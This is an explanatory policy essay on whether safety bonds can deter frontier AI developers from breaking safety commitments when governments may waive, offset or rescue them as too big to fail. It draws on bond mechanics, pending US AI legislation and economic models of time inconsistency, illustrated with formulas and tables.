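# Too-big-to-fail expectations and the enforceability of safety bonds on strategically important AI firms

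## What a safety bond is and how it is meant to bind an AI developer

A safety bond is money or property that a company pledges in advance and loses if it breaks a stated safety commitment. Forfeiture is the taking of that money or property after a court, a regulator or another agreed judge establishes a breach. Builders, mine operators and importers routinely post similar bonds. Frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that train the most capable AI models, could post bonds to back their promises about how they test and release those models.

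A bond works by making a company expect to lose money if it breaks a safety commitment. A company that is sure it will lose $2 billion for skipping a safety test has a reason to run the test, but that reason is much weaker if the company expects the government to let it off. Governments have let companies off before, especially large banks that they treated as too big to fail. A firm is called too big to fail when people believe its collapse would harm others so much that the government will prevent it. If people come to believe the same of AI developers, a bond that looks severe on paper may not deter them.

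### A builder's bond

Suppose a town hires a builder to put up a school for $20 million. Before work starts, the builder gives the town a performance bond, in which a third party called the surety promises to pay the town up to $20 million if the builder fails to finish the job. The surety is usually an insurance company, and the builder pays it a fee. The town holds no cash. In the United States, the Miller Act of 1935 required such bonds on large federal construction contracts.

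Suppose the builder walks off the site. The town declares a default, the surety investigates, and a court settles any dispute between them. If the claim is valid and a replacement builder costs $6 million more than the town still had to pay under the original contract, the surety pays the town $6 million. It then claims that money back from the original builder under an agreement the builder signed at the outset. This protects the town and gives the builder a reason to be careful. Because a bankrupt builder might not be able to repay, the surety also has a reason to check the builder's accounts closely before it signs the bond.

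Several of these roles change when the bond secures AI safety. The developer has no client who hired it to be safe, so the likely payee is a public agency or a fund for victims. A breach may also be harder to detect than a half-built school. It might be the release of a model without a promised test, which an outsider can establish only with access to the developer's records. The builder's bond covers the town's actual loss up to a limit, whereas a safety bond has to be large enough to make the breach unprofitable, even if nobody has yet come to harm.

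### Cash, sureties, promises and shares

A developer could back a $2 billion bond in several ways, and the choice determines what a government would have to do to spare the developer from losing the money.

The developer can deposit cash or Treasury bills with a custodian, such as a bank acting as trustee, so that the money has left the company before any breach. If the deposit agreement requires the custodian to pay as soon as the agreed judge finds a breach, the developer can be spared only if someone visibly overturns the finding or orders the money returned. This arrangement is expensive. If the developer could earn 10% on its money and the bills pay 4%, a $2 billion deposit costs it $120 million a year in forgone returns.

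A surety's promise ties up much less of the developer's money, adds the surety's assets to the developer's own, and gives an outside company a stake in the developer's conduct. But the public agency must make the claim, and it can spare the developer by choosing not to. The surety must also be able to pay, and the market for this kind of cover is thin. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that insurers cannot currently cover extreme AI catastrophes because they have no stable record of past losses from which to set a price, and because one disaster could exceed the capital of any single insurer. A fixed $2 billion bond avoids the second problem by capping the surety's loss, but the surety would still have no such record for setting a price. Insurers are also pulling back from AI more widely, according to Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat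 from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), which proposes four policy interventions to build up a market for AI insurance.

The cheapest bond is the developer's own unsecured promise to pay $2 billion after a breach, with no money set aside. The agency must collect from whatever the company has at the time. If the company is insolvent, the agency ranks alongside the other unsecured creditors, and if it is only short of cash, the demand may make it insolvent. A government that wants to spare the company can do so by not demanding payment.

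A safety bond can take the form of pledged shares. The developer or its main owners hand shares to a custodian, who transfers them to the public after a breach. The owners lose part of the company, but the company keeps its cash and can keep its computers running, so the government has less reason to fear the forfeiture. However, news of a serious breach would probably push down the share price just as the public received the shares, and a government that holds the shares, or is about to, profits when the company does well.

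### What a lawsuit cannot threaten

AI Frontiers reports that in November 2025 seven families sued frontier AI developers, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Courts can handle claims of that size, but problems arise when the damages exceed what the company can pay.

A court can take only what a company owns, and under limited liability the shareholders lose no more than they invested. A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, so the threat of damages beyond those assets does not deter it. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that, under a rule that makes people pay for any harm they cause, those with too few assets take too little care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists judgment-proofness among the distortions that insurance might correct and describes it as a cap on the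 company's downside.

In a hypothetical case, a developer with $50 billion in assets could save $100 million by skipping a test, but doing so would add a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm to the public would be $500 million. The developer can't lose more than its $50 billion, so its own expected loss would be $50 million, which is less than it would save by skipping the test.

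The richer the developer, the larger the disaster must be before this cap matters, and the biggest AI companies could pay for a good deal of damage. The argument from judgment-proofness therefore concerns extreme harms. For those, a bond has an advantage that depends little on its size, because the developer loses it for skipping the test whether or not the disaster follows. However, a bond does not make the company richer, and no developer can post more than it can raise or persuade a surety to promise.

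The voluntary alternative is the safety framework, a document in which a frontier developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Developers write these frameworks themselves and can change them at will, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* and *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. *The Path* also claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. That claim is easier to dispute, because ARI campaigns for binding rules and relies on its own judgment of what counts as walking back. A bond would solve the problem only if it fixed the commitment as well as the money, since a developer that could amend the framework its bond secures could escape a breach by changing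 the terms.

### How large the bond must be

A company that weighs gains against losses will keep its commitment if the loss it expects from a breach is at least as large as the gain, *G*. The expected loss is the size of the bond, *B*, multiplied by the probability of losing it, *p*. The condition is therefore *p × B ≥ G*, or *B ≥ G / p*.

A gain of $1 billion and a 50% chance that a breach is established require a bond of $2 billion.

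The gain and the probability are both hard to estimate. The gain from releasing a model early may be a lead of a few months over rivals, and the developer knows much better than the regulator what that lead is worth. The probability combines the chance that somebody notices the breach with the chance that they can prove it. The simple formula also assumes that proof always leads to forfeiture.

### What developers stand to lose in late 2026

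American law already puts some money at risk through fines, which a public lawyer must go to court to collect. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois, all of which are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and a report on each model they release. An analysis for the California Assembly calls this a "very light-touch approach" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are tiny compared with a required bond of $2 billion. They are small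 partly because of what legislators would accept. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

Congress is considering much larger penalties. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a developer that spends at least $1 billion on AI over three years and takes in more than $50 million to publish a safety framework, comply with it and hire an outside auditor every year. Each violation would cost up to $1 million, and each day would count as a new violation. The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Defying such an order would cost up to $10 million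 per violation per day, and a person who did so willfully could face up to ten years in prison.

At $1 million a day, fines for a single continuing violation would take 2,000 days, about five and a half years, to reach the bond's $2 billion. At $10 million a day, they would take 200 days. Several violations at once would shorten both periods, and for many developers a suspended model would hurt more than the fine. The bill also leaves the developer a good deal of room, since it may make a material change to its framework as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days.

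Another pending bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets higher penalties. A company could owe up to $2 million for each day of a violation and ten times as much for each day it ignored an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting that bill so that stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on November 29 that she had not released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, since Democrats won both chambers in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two other bills that would widen the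 right to sue by making developers liable for hacking by AI agents, though neither would make it easier to collect from a judgment-proof company.

Insurance proposals come closer to a bond because they put money aside before anything goes wrong. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues for a narrow mandate under which a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover a few major developers for catastrophic risks. The mandate would bar "pure captives", insurers that a company sets up to insure itself, because they would leave the risk with that company. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, develops the idea of a mutual in which the developers' own money would be at risk.

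The proposal in AI Frontiers uses catastrophe bonds, which work differently from safety bonds. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them a yearly fee for carrying the risk. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the entity pays out the investors' money. The commentary assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a fee of 10% to 14% of the sum invested. Five developers paying about $10 million each could then support $350 million to $500 million of cover, and regulators could make such cover a condition of a license. The developer's incentive to improve safety comes from the fee, which would rise with a poor safety rating. But a developer that causes the catastrophe does not lose the collateral, and a surcharge on $10 million a year is a weak deterrent when the potential gain is $1 billion.

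No American statute or public contract is known to require a frontier developer to put up money that it forfeits for breaking a safety commitment. The FRONTIER Act as introduced contains no duty to post a bond or buy insurance, and the accord that leading AI executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports. A loan, a data-center lease or a government purchase agreement could contain a clause that works like a bond, but most such agreements are confidential.

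### The question and its four premises

A safety bond may deter a developer less if the government requiring it also considers the developer vital to national security or the economy. Trout uses the term charity hazard for the distortion that arises when the prospect of a bailout or subsidy caps a company's losses. In the formula above, that prospect has the same effect as reducing the bond. If a developer expects the government to collect only half the time after a proven breach, a $2 billion bond deters it no more than a $1 billion bond that the government always collects.

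The argument that this will happen to AI developers has four premises:

1. The government sees the firm as vital.
2. When forfeiture falls due, the government will prefer leniency, whether by forgiving the debt, handing the money back by another route or keeping the firm afloat.
3. The firm, its lenders and its insurers expect this leniency in advance. They could be wrong about it and still act on it, at least until the first forfeiture.
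4. Their expectation weakens the bond and moves its cost to the public.

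## Three ways a government can cancel a forfeiture

Suppose a court finds that an AI developer broke its safety commitment, so its $4 billion bond falls due. A government that wants to spare the company can waive the forfeiture, or offset it by giving the company something of value afterwards. It can also let the loss push the company toward collapse and then rescue it with public money. A developer that expects a waiver, offset or rescue usually has less reason to fear losing the bond. Rescue is the complicated case, because a government can save a company and still leave its shareholders with nothing.

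### Waiver, offset and rescue

A waiver is a decision to collect only part of a bond that is due, or none of it. The agency might never send the surety a claim, or it might settle a $4 billion debt for $1 billion. It might let the developer run the skipped test six months late and treat the matter as closed. Officials can also be lenient earlier, by investigating slowly or not at all. That makes it less likely that anyone will establish the breach, which helps the developer just as much, and it leaves no decision for a journalist or a court to examine.

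In an offset, the public receives the forfeited bond, but the government then returns part of the firm's loss through a contract, a cheap loan or a tax credit. Trout makes a similar point about disasters, writing that favorable loans or contracts that help a critical industry recover faster are subsidies too, even when they don't bail out an insolvent firm.

Offsets to a forfeiture can be hard to see. Block (1992), in *Overt and Covert Bailouts*, distinguished open rescues, such as loan guarantees, from subtler help through special tax breaks or relief from burdensome regulation. After the financial crisis, Block (2010), in *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, called for the federal budget to account for help given through the tax system and regulation. A Washington University in St. Louis summary of her research, *Businesses still benefitting from hidden federal bailouts*, lists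 new tax credits, generous readings of the tax rules and Federal Reserve support outside the normal budget. A relaxed rule that saves a developer $500 million is worth as much to it as a $500 million check, but the savings would not appear in an appropriations bill.

A rescue is public action that keeps a failing firm operating. Block distinguishes bailouts, which are meant to stop a particular enterprise or industry from collapsing, from ordinary subsidies, which encourage an activity and often go to healthy and unhealthy firms alike. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use Block's categories to call a 2026 bill on energy and data centers a covert bailout. They worry that the bill would shield the industry when a financial bubble bursts. But the bill would help data-center builders whether or not they were failing, so most of that help is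 a subsidy by Block's test. The help is not an offset either, because no developer has forfeited anything that it could return.

### The expected loss with leniency

Leniency lowers the loss that a developer expects from a breach, and a short formula shows by how much:

*expected loss = d(1 − w)(1 − c)B*

Here *B* is the bond, *d* is the chance that someone establishes the breach, *w* is the chance that the government then waives the bond, and *c* is the share of the loss that later support makes up. The product *d(1 − w)(1 − c)* replaces the single probability *p* in the simpler rule that the bond must be at least *G / p*.

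In this illustrative example, a developer with a $4 billion bond would gain $1 billion by breaking its commitment, and there is an even chance that a breach is discovered and proved.

| What the developer expects | *w* | *c* | Expected loss | Bond needed to deter a $1 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leniency | 0 | 0 | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Offset only | 0 | 0.4 | $1.2 billion | $3.3 billion |
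| Waiver only | 0.5 | 0 | $1.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Waiver and offset | 0.5 | 0.4 | $0.6 billion | $6.7 billion |

If the developer expects no leniency, the bond is twice as large as it needs to be. If it expects only an offset, it still has more to lose than to gain, and if it expects only a waiver, the gain and loss are equal. If it expects both, it stands to gain $1 billion and lose $0.6 billion, so the bond no longer deters it. The regulator would then have to require a bond of about $6.7 billion to restore deterrence.

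The same formula covers partial waivers. If the agency always settles for half the bond, the developer expects to pay the same amount as if the agency waived the whole bond half the time.

Raising the bond to make up for possible waivers may make a waiver more likely, because forfeiture would hurt the company more. Suppose that raising the bond to $6.7 billion pushes the chance of waiver from 50% to 60%. The company's expected loss is then $0.8 billion, and the regulator needs a bond of $8.3 billion. If the chance of waiver rises fast enough as the bond grows, no bond is large enough.

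The developer's decision whether to run the test depends on what it believes *w* and *c* to be at the time. Its lenders' and insurers' beliefs about them also matter, because they affect what the developer pays for the bond and how closely anyone watches the developer.

### A defense contract a month later

Suppose a developer forfeits $4 billion and a month later wins a $4 billion defense contract. If the work costs the company $3.6 billion, the contract is worth $0.4 billion in profit, so *c* can be no higher than 0.1. Counting the whole contract as a refund would make *c* equal to 1, but that ignores the cost of the work.

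The offset may well be zero. The contract offsets the forfeiture only to the extent that the company won it, or won better terms, because of the forfeiture. If the company would have won it anyway on the same terms, the owners are still $4 billion poorer than they would have been, as the bond intended. Large procurements usually take much longer than a month, so officials had probably chosen the bidders before the forfeiture. This makes it less likely that the contract was compensation, but someone could still have changed the final choice or the price. If the records show that the government paid $1 billion more than a qualified rival had asked, in order to make up for the forfeiture, the offset is $1 billion and *c* is 0.25.

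An offset is also worth less to the company the later it arrives. At a 10% annual discount rate, $1.6 billion due in five years is worth about $1 billion today. For a $4 billion bond, that delay cuts *c* from 0.4 to 0.25.

None of this is a rescue, because the company did not need the contract to survive. Even a developer with plenty of cash can receive an offset.

### Saving the firm or saving its owners

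The formula has no variable for rescue because a rescue can be worth a great deal to the owners or nothing. Suppose losing the $4 billion leaves a developer unable to repay its lenders, and the government decides that the company must keep operating.

The government could give the company $4 billion. Then *c* would be 1, and the forfeiture would have cost the owners nothing.

The government could also lend the company the money, and the value of the loan to the company depends on the interest rate. CBO, the budget office of the US Congress, says a common way to estimate the fair value of a government loan is to discount the projected payments at market interest rates. If the government lends $4 billion for five years at 4%, and private lenders would have asked for 12%, the company saves $320 million a year. Those savings are worth about $1.15 billion today, so *c* is roughly 0.29. The official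 budget figure would normally be lower. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs* explains that the official method discounts at the Treasury's own interest rates and that switching to fair value would be expected to raise the estimated cost.

The government could instead put in $4 billion for new shares and cancel the old ones. The company would keep its staff and computers, and the public would own it. The former owners would lose the bond and everything else they had in the company, so *c* would be zero.

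The last case shows why a rescue does not always undo a forfeiture. Owners who expect to lose everything have a strong reason to avoid a breach that could bring the company down, even if they are certain the government will keep it running. Expecting the company to survive weakens the bond only if the owners also expect to keep some of its value.

But canceling the old shares does not penalize lenders or managers. Lenders who expect a rescue to repay them in full have no reason to worry about the company's safety record. Managers, who decide whether to run the test, may keep their jobs and salaries. Owners also can't be sure which terms they would get. Casey and Posner (2015), in *A Framework for Bailout Regulation*, studied the 2008 and 2009 bailouts and earlier ones, and found the crisis interventions "marred by" an ad hoc and politicized quality. An owner who sees equal chances of a gift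 and of losing everything will act as though *c* were 0.5.

### When someone else puts up the money

So far the $4 billion has been the developer's own money. If the developer instead borrows it, or pays a surety to promise it, a forfeiture can also cause losses for the lender or surety.

A government can cancel a forfeiture by repaying the loan that funded the bond. When a developer borrows $4 billion for its bond, it deposits the money with a custodian, who pays the agency after a breach. The developer still owes the lender $4 billion. If it can repay, its owners bear the loss, and if it can't, part of the loss should fall on the lender, who took that risk in return for interest. But if the government rescues the developer and repays its lenders in full, the Treasury pays out as much as the agency received, so the public has funded the penalty.

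The government can also end up covering a forfeiture that a surety has guaranteed. The surety pays the agency, and the developer must then reimburse the surety under their agreement. If that would bankrupt the developer, the government may lend it the money, and $4 billion goes from the Treasury through the developer to the surety. A loss of that size could also threaten the surety, and the government might rescue the surety instead.

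If lenders and sureties expect, before they sign, that the government will step in, they will charge less because they expect to lose less. They will also have less reason to check whether the developer runs its tests. The private stake then becomes an implicit guarantee, an unwritten and unpriced expectation that the government will bear the loss. Block quotes a 1991 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, on enterprises with federal ties, such as the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The government had no legal obligation to protect these enterprises' creditors, but the ties led creditors to "behave like insured depositors."

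The subsidy is the fair price of this protection minus what the developer paid for it. Suppose lenders would charge 9% on the $4 billion if they were sure that no rescue would come, but charge 7% because they expect one. The difference is 2% of $4 billion, or $80 million a year, which is roughly what a private guarantor would have to charge for the same protection. The developer pays the government nothing, so the subsidy is $80 million a year. If the government charged $30 million a year for its backing, the subsidy would be $50 million a year.

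The developer benefits from the lower rate as long as lenders expect a rescue, even if the government does not intend to provide one. The public loses money only if a rescue takes place. Researchers have tried to measure such subsidies for banks from borrowing costs.

Reduced monitoring by lenders matters as well as cheaper borrowing. A lender with $4 billion at risk might insist on seeing the developer's test results, or raise its rate when the developer postpones a test. Without that scrutiny, the agency has to find breaches by itself and will probably find fewer, so *d* falls too.

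Governments sometimes put a guarantee in writing and charge for it. Under the Price-Anderson Act, commercial insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from an American nuclear accident and the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, with the government as a backstop. *Underwriting the Agent Economy (2026)* points out that promising a backstop in advance lets the government require premiums or security measures in return. It also reports that the nuclear scheme has made the government a modest profit. Trout is more doubtful about the pricing, because the nuclear scheme and a similar one for terrorism insurance charge more or less flat rates, which give careful companies no discount. He also cites evidence that the terrorism scheme made insurers less careful than comparable schemes abroad did.

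### When the bond is small change

A $4 billion bond might be small compared with the developer's cash. In 2025, Trout put the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each, and he thought it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion liability would leave any of them unable to pay. Forfeiting $4 billion would not threaten such a company's survival or anyone who depends on it, so no one could seriously justify a waiver by claiming that the company is too big to fail.

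Officials could still waive the forfeiture for other reasons. They might want to stay on good terms with a military supplier, or to avoid an embarrassing story about a company they had praised. A bond small enough to be forfeited without harm could also be too small to deter a breach.

The concern is stronger for a developer that is important but short of cash. Trout noted that most of the smaller startups' assets were intangible, such as algorithms, brands and staff knowledge, which are hard to sell when a company defaults. If a developer has $5 billion in the bank, a $4 billion forfeiture takes most of it, and a warning that the company may collapse is believable. The startups have grown since Trout wrote, and Anthropic, which he counted among them, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Judging whether a particular bond threatens a particular developer therefore requires current accounts.

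### Breach, disaster and cash crisis

Three different events could lead a government to be lenient, and they affect the bond in different ways.

A developer might break its commitment without harming anyone, for example by releasing a model before a promised test. The company is healthy, so there is nothing to rescue, and the most likely form of leniency is a quiet waiver, with no victims to object. The voluntary accord that AI executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 includes commitments on controls and audits, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). A company could skip an audit without harming anyone, but it would have no bond to lose. A harmless breach would probably be the most common kind for a bond that secures testing, and the argument about rescue explains least about it.

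A disaster is different because the forfeiture would come with lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps an order to suspend the model. Together, these losses could cause a company to fail even if it could easily have paid the bond alone. Trout argues that charity hazard arises in this industry only if a catastrophe is large enough to set off an emergency response and the industry seems critical to the economy or national security. He thinks the known risks already meet the first condition and that the industry looks increasingly likely to meet the second.

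A disaster might not bring leniency. Trout himself notes that an AI accident might provoke a regulatory backlash, which would make a bailout less likely. His brief look at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggested that the government showed the companies responsible little charity, although they did rely on public emergency services. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law (2026)* adds that government delay after an AI incident may do less damage than delay in a pandemic or financial crisis, which weakens the case for unconditional public cover. This is probably true of a leaked database, but a failure that shut down hospitals or power plants would be as urgent as a bank run.

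After a disaster, the government could rescue the developer in a weekend, long before anyone proved a breach, which could take years. By the time a court ordered forfeiture, the government might own shares in the developer or have lent it money, so it would bear part of the loss if it took the bond.

The last possibility is a cash crisis unrelated to safety, in which investors stop lending or customers find cheaper models, and the developer can't pay its bills. In October 2026 the investor Steve Eisman said he thought the US economy would go into recession immediately if OpenAI went bankrupt, though he stressed that he was not predicting it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Steve Eisman Warns OpenAI Is Now So Important*. A month later Anthropic's shares fell more than 20% within about a day of the company going public, and a watchdog group urged lawmakers to rule out any rescue, as Common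 Dreams' *'Not One Dollar'* reported.

A cash crisis affects the bond in two ways, even though no breach has occurred and no bond is due. First, the developer may ask for its deposit back, and the government could return it as part of a rescue, leaving nothing to forfeit later. Second, lenders charge one interest rate for all the ways a developer might fail. If they expect a rescue in a cash crisis, they will charge less and monitor the developer less, even if they expect no leniency after a safety failure.

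For the owners, the effect may be the opposite. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who separate insolvency caused by poor profits from insolvency caused by accident costs. A company that mainly fears the first spends too little on care, while one that mainly fears the second may spend more than is efficient. So a government that protected a developer from cash crises, but never from the results of its own safety failures, might make it more careful. But a disaster soon becomes a cash crisis, and few outsiders could separate the two.

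In October 2026, House Democrats drafted a resolution stating that Congress must refuse extra funds or "exceptional regulatory support" to companies facing insolvency because of stress in the AI market, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. The resolution covers only financial distress, so it would not stop an agency from waiving a bond for a developer that could easily pay.

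### Empty pockets, captured regulators and legal caps

Expected leniency and judgment-proofness both mean that a developer pays less than it owes, but a judgment-proof developer lacks the money, while one that expects a waiver may have plenty. The remedies differ too. Shavell (2005) analyzed a rule that would let people engage in a risky activity only if they held a minimum amount of assets. Such a rule makes a company better able to pay, but it doesn't make the government collect, and the government may be even more anxious to protect a richer company.

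Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees, for example because officials hold shares in it or hope to work there. The House Democrats' draft resolution makes a similar allegation, that the White House's AI adviser was invested in at least 449 companies tied to AI while pushing to remove government obstacles. An official with no such ties might still waive a bond if forfeiture threatened a service that hospitals or the military relied on. Stricter ethics rules would remove only the motive of personal gain. The two motives can reinforce each other, because an industry that lobbies well may persuade the government that it is indispensable. Trout mentions that many commentators suspect the AI industry of this.

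Lawmakers set a legal cap on what a company can owe before anything goes wrong. Dari Mattiacci (2003) treats such caps, along with limited liability, as a source of judgment-proofness, because under either one a company bears only part of the harm. But a cap is public. If the law limits forfeiture to $1 billion, a regulator can see that *B* is $1 billion and may be too small, and lenders and sureties can set their prices accordingly. A waiver depends on what officials decide at the time, so the developer has to guess what they will do, and nobody outside the company knows what it has guessed.

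A White House task force recommended in November 2026 that agencies give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they report cybersecurity problems voluntarily and in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This leniency is conditional, limited in time and announced in advance, so it is closer to a cap than to a waiver. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer see it as protection for AI developers against claims over hacks by their own models, but the other accounts don't support that reading. Newsroom America describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks, and CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes a discussion of critical infrastructure providers. A developer might qualify if someone hacked it, but neither account describes relief from a penalty for skipping a safety test.

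## Why a promise to enforce the bond is hard to keep

A regulator can sincerely intend to take a developer's bond after a breach and still decide against it when the time comes. Before the breach, the threat of forfeiture gives the developer a reason to run its tests. Afterwards, taking the money can't undo the skipped test, and it may do harm, for instance if the company fails and hospitals lose software they rely on. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a policy announced in advance is no longer the announcer's best choice when it has to be applied.

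The developer can foresee this, so it may expect a waiver even from honest and competent officials. Economists analyzed versions of this problem in floods, charity and state-owned factories long before anyone proposed safety bonds for AI.

### Houses on a flood plain

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, imagined a flood plain on which society would be better off if nobody built houses. If people knew that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But once the houses are standing, it is worth paying to protect them. People foresee this and build, and the army's engineers then build the levees. The government can't prevent this by announcing that it won't protect the houses, because nobody would believe it, but it could by outlawing building there.

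The argument has three premises: people decide what to do today partly by guessing what the government will do later, their guesses are at least roughly right, and officials later do what is best from then on, treating what people have already done as fixed. Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if officials choose it this way at every date. Such a policy is generally worse than the best one the government could have announced and kept to, because officials ignore how expectations of their choice affected what people did beforehand.

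Customers and investors who have come to depend on a developer by the time it breaks its commitment are like houses built on a floodplain, and waiving the safety bond is like building a levee to protect them. The best policy to announce is that the government will always take the bond. But the time-consistent policy, the one the government would still choose after a breach, is to take the bond only when forfeiture would do more good than harm from then on.

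A promise to enforce the bond can be hard to keep even when officials are neither corrupt nor shortsighted. Kydland and Prescott wrote that policymakers should follow rules, but not because policymakers are "stupid or evil." Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stressed that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, with no greedy despot and no conflict between groups. Replacing captured regulators with public-spirited ones would therefore not solve it. The scientific background to Kydland and Prescott's Nobel Prize (2004) describes the problem as common to many policy decisions, such as setting tax rates.

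Governments do keep some promises that they are later tempted to break, such as patents. Once somebody has invented a drug, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but then fewer people would bother to invent the next one. Kydland and Prescott observed that few people would seriously consider refusing protection to inventions that already exist. However, a patent owner will sue a government that breaks its promise, whereas a safety bond benefits the general public, who may never hear that an agency has waived it.

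### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan described a more personal form of the problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. A Samaritan gives money to a man in need, hoping he will find work, but he doesn't look for any. If she stopped giving, he would eventually look for a job, but she would have to watch him go hungry first. So she keeps giving, and he has no reason to look for work.

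The argument assumes that the Samaritan wants to change the recipient's behavior, that refusing help hurts her, and that the recipient knows this. The economist Alain Marciano, writing in ProMarket, explains that the dilemma disappears if she enjoys giving for its own sake, because she is then content with the situation. Likewise, a government that wanted its AI developers to prosper and didn't care about their tests would waive the bond without facing a dilemma.

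Buchanan thought that Samaritans needed what he called strategic courage, the willingness to suffer now for a better result later, and that modern people had become less willing to do this. Where people lacked that courage, he thought institutions could help, such as constitutional rules that everyone had agreed to. Kydland and Prescott put less weight on character. Their view seems closer to the truth for a bond, because the official who enforces it suffers little of the harm herself. Most of the harm falls on the developer's staff and customers, who never agreed to bear it, and the more an official cares about them, the harder it is for her to enforce the bond.

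Marciano also describes how Buchanan applied the idea to property rights. Owners will not enforce their rights if enforcement costs more than the violation, so the violator has nothing to fear. An agency entitled to a bond is in much the same position.

Giving in once also affects people who weren't involved. FEE, a free-market advocacy group, retells Buchanan's example of a teacher who raises one complaining student's grade. This is easy at the time, but more students then complain. If an agency settles a $4 billion forfeiture for $1 billion, the next developer's lawyers will start negotiating from $1 billion.

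### Finishing a project that should never have started

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied state-owned firms under socialism. These firms didn't fear bankruptcy because the state covered their losses. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint, meaning that a firm's income doesn't limit its spending because somebody else will make up the difference. According to the summary of his work in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995), these firms paid little attention to profit, and inefficient ones multiplied.

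Most explanations of why the state kept paying were political, such as its fear of unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin showed that a lender who cares only about profit can keep paying too. In their model, a good project takes one period to finish and a poor one takes two. Each period costs the same, and the lender can't tell the two kinds apart at the start.

Suppose a poor project takes two periods, costs $1 billion per period, and pays the lender $1.4 billion when finished. No lender would knowingly fund it, because it loses $0.6 billion overall. But the lender discovers that the project is poor only after spending the first $1 billion. If it stops then, it loses that $1 billion. If it spends another $1 billion, it gets $1.4 billion back and loses only $0.6 billion, so it carries on. Managers of poor projects benefit if their projects are finished and suffer if lenders stop them, so they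 apply for loans only because they know the lender will carry on.

A lender that cared about society as a whole would be even more lenient than a private bank. If finishing the project would bring the lender only $0.8 billion but would be worth another $0.4 billion to the managers, a private bank would refuse to pay the second $1 billion. A benevolent government would pay it, because the combined benefit of $1.2 billion exceeds the cost.

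The model predicts that careless developers will post a bond if they expect the government to relent, because they still get the license or contract that comes with it. If the government is sure to take the bond, a developer that already knows it will miss its testing deadlines should refuse to post one. The public's dependence on the developer, which nobody can quickly undo, corresponds to the money already spent in the model.

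Dewatripont and Maskin also discussed threatening managers with jail, but noted in passing that the threat may not be believable if the project can't be finished without those managers. Likewise, the engineers who released an AI model without testing it may be the people best able to repair it.

### The largest bond a government would take

A two-stage game shows how these arguments limit the size of a bond. In the first stage, a developer that has posted a bond decides whether to break its commitment. If it does, there is a 50% chance that someone proves the breach. In the second stage, the government decides whether to take the bond or waive it.

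Taking the bond keeps the government's promise credible, which is worth *R* because it makes future developers more careful. But losing the money may cause the firm to fail, which would do damage *D* to everyone else. The government therefore takes the bond only if *R* is at least *D* multiplied by the probability that forfeiture causes the firm to fail.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *R* is $3 billion, *D* is $60 billion, and each $1 billion taken raises the chance of failure by one percentage point.

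| Bond | Chance that forfeiture sinks the firm | Expected damage | Government's choice | Developer's expected loss from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 2% | $1.2 billion | Takes it | $1.0 billion |
| $4 billion | 4% | $2.4 billion | Takes it | $2.0 billion |
| $5 billion | 5% | $3.0 billion | Takes it | $2.5 billion |
| $6 billion | 6% | $3.6 billion | Waives it | $0 |
| $10 billion | 10% | $6.0 billion | Waives it | $0 |

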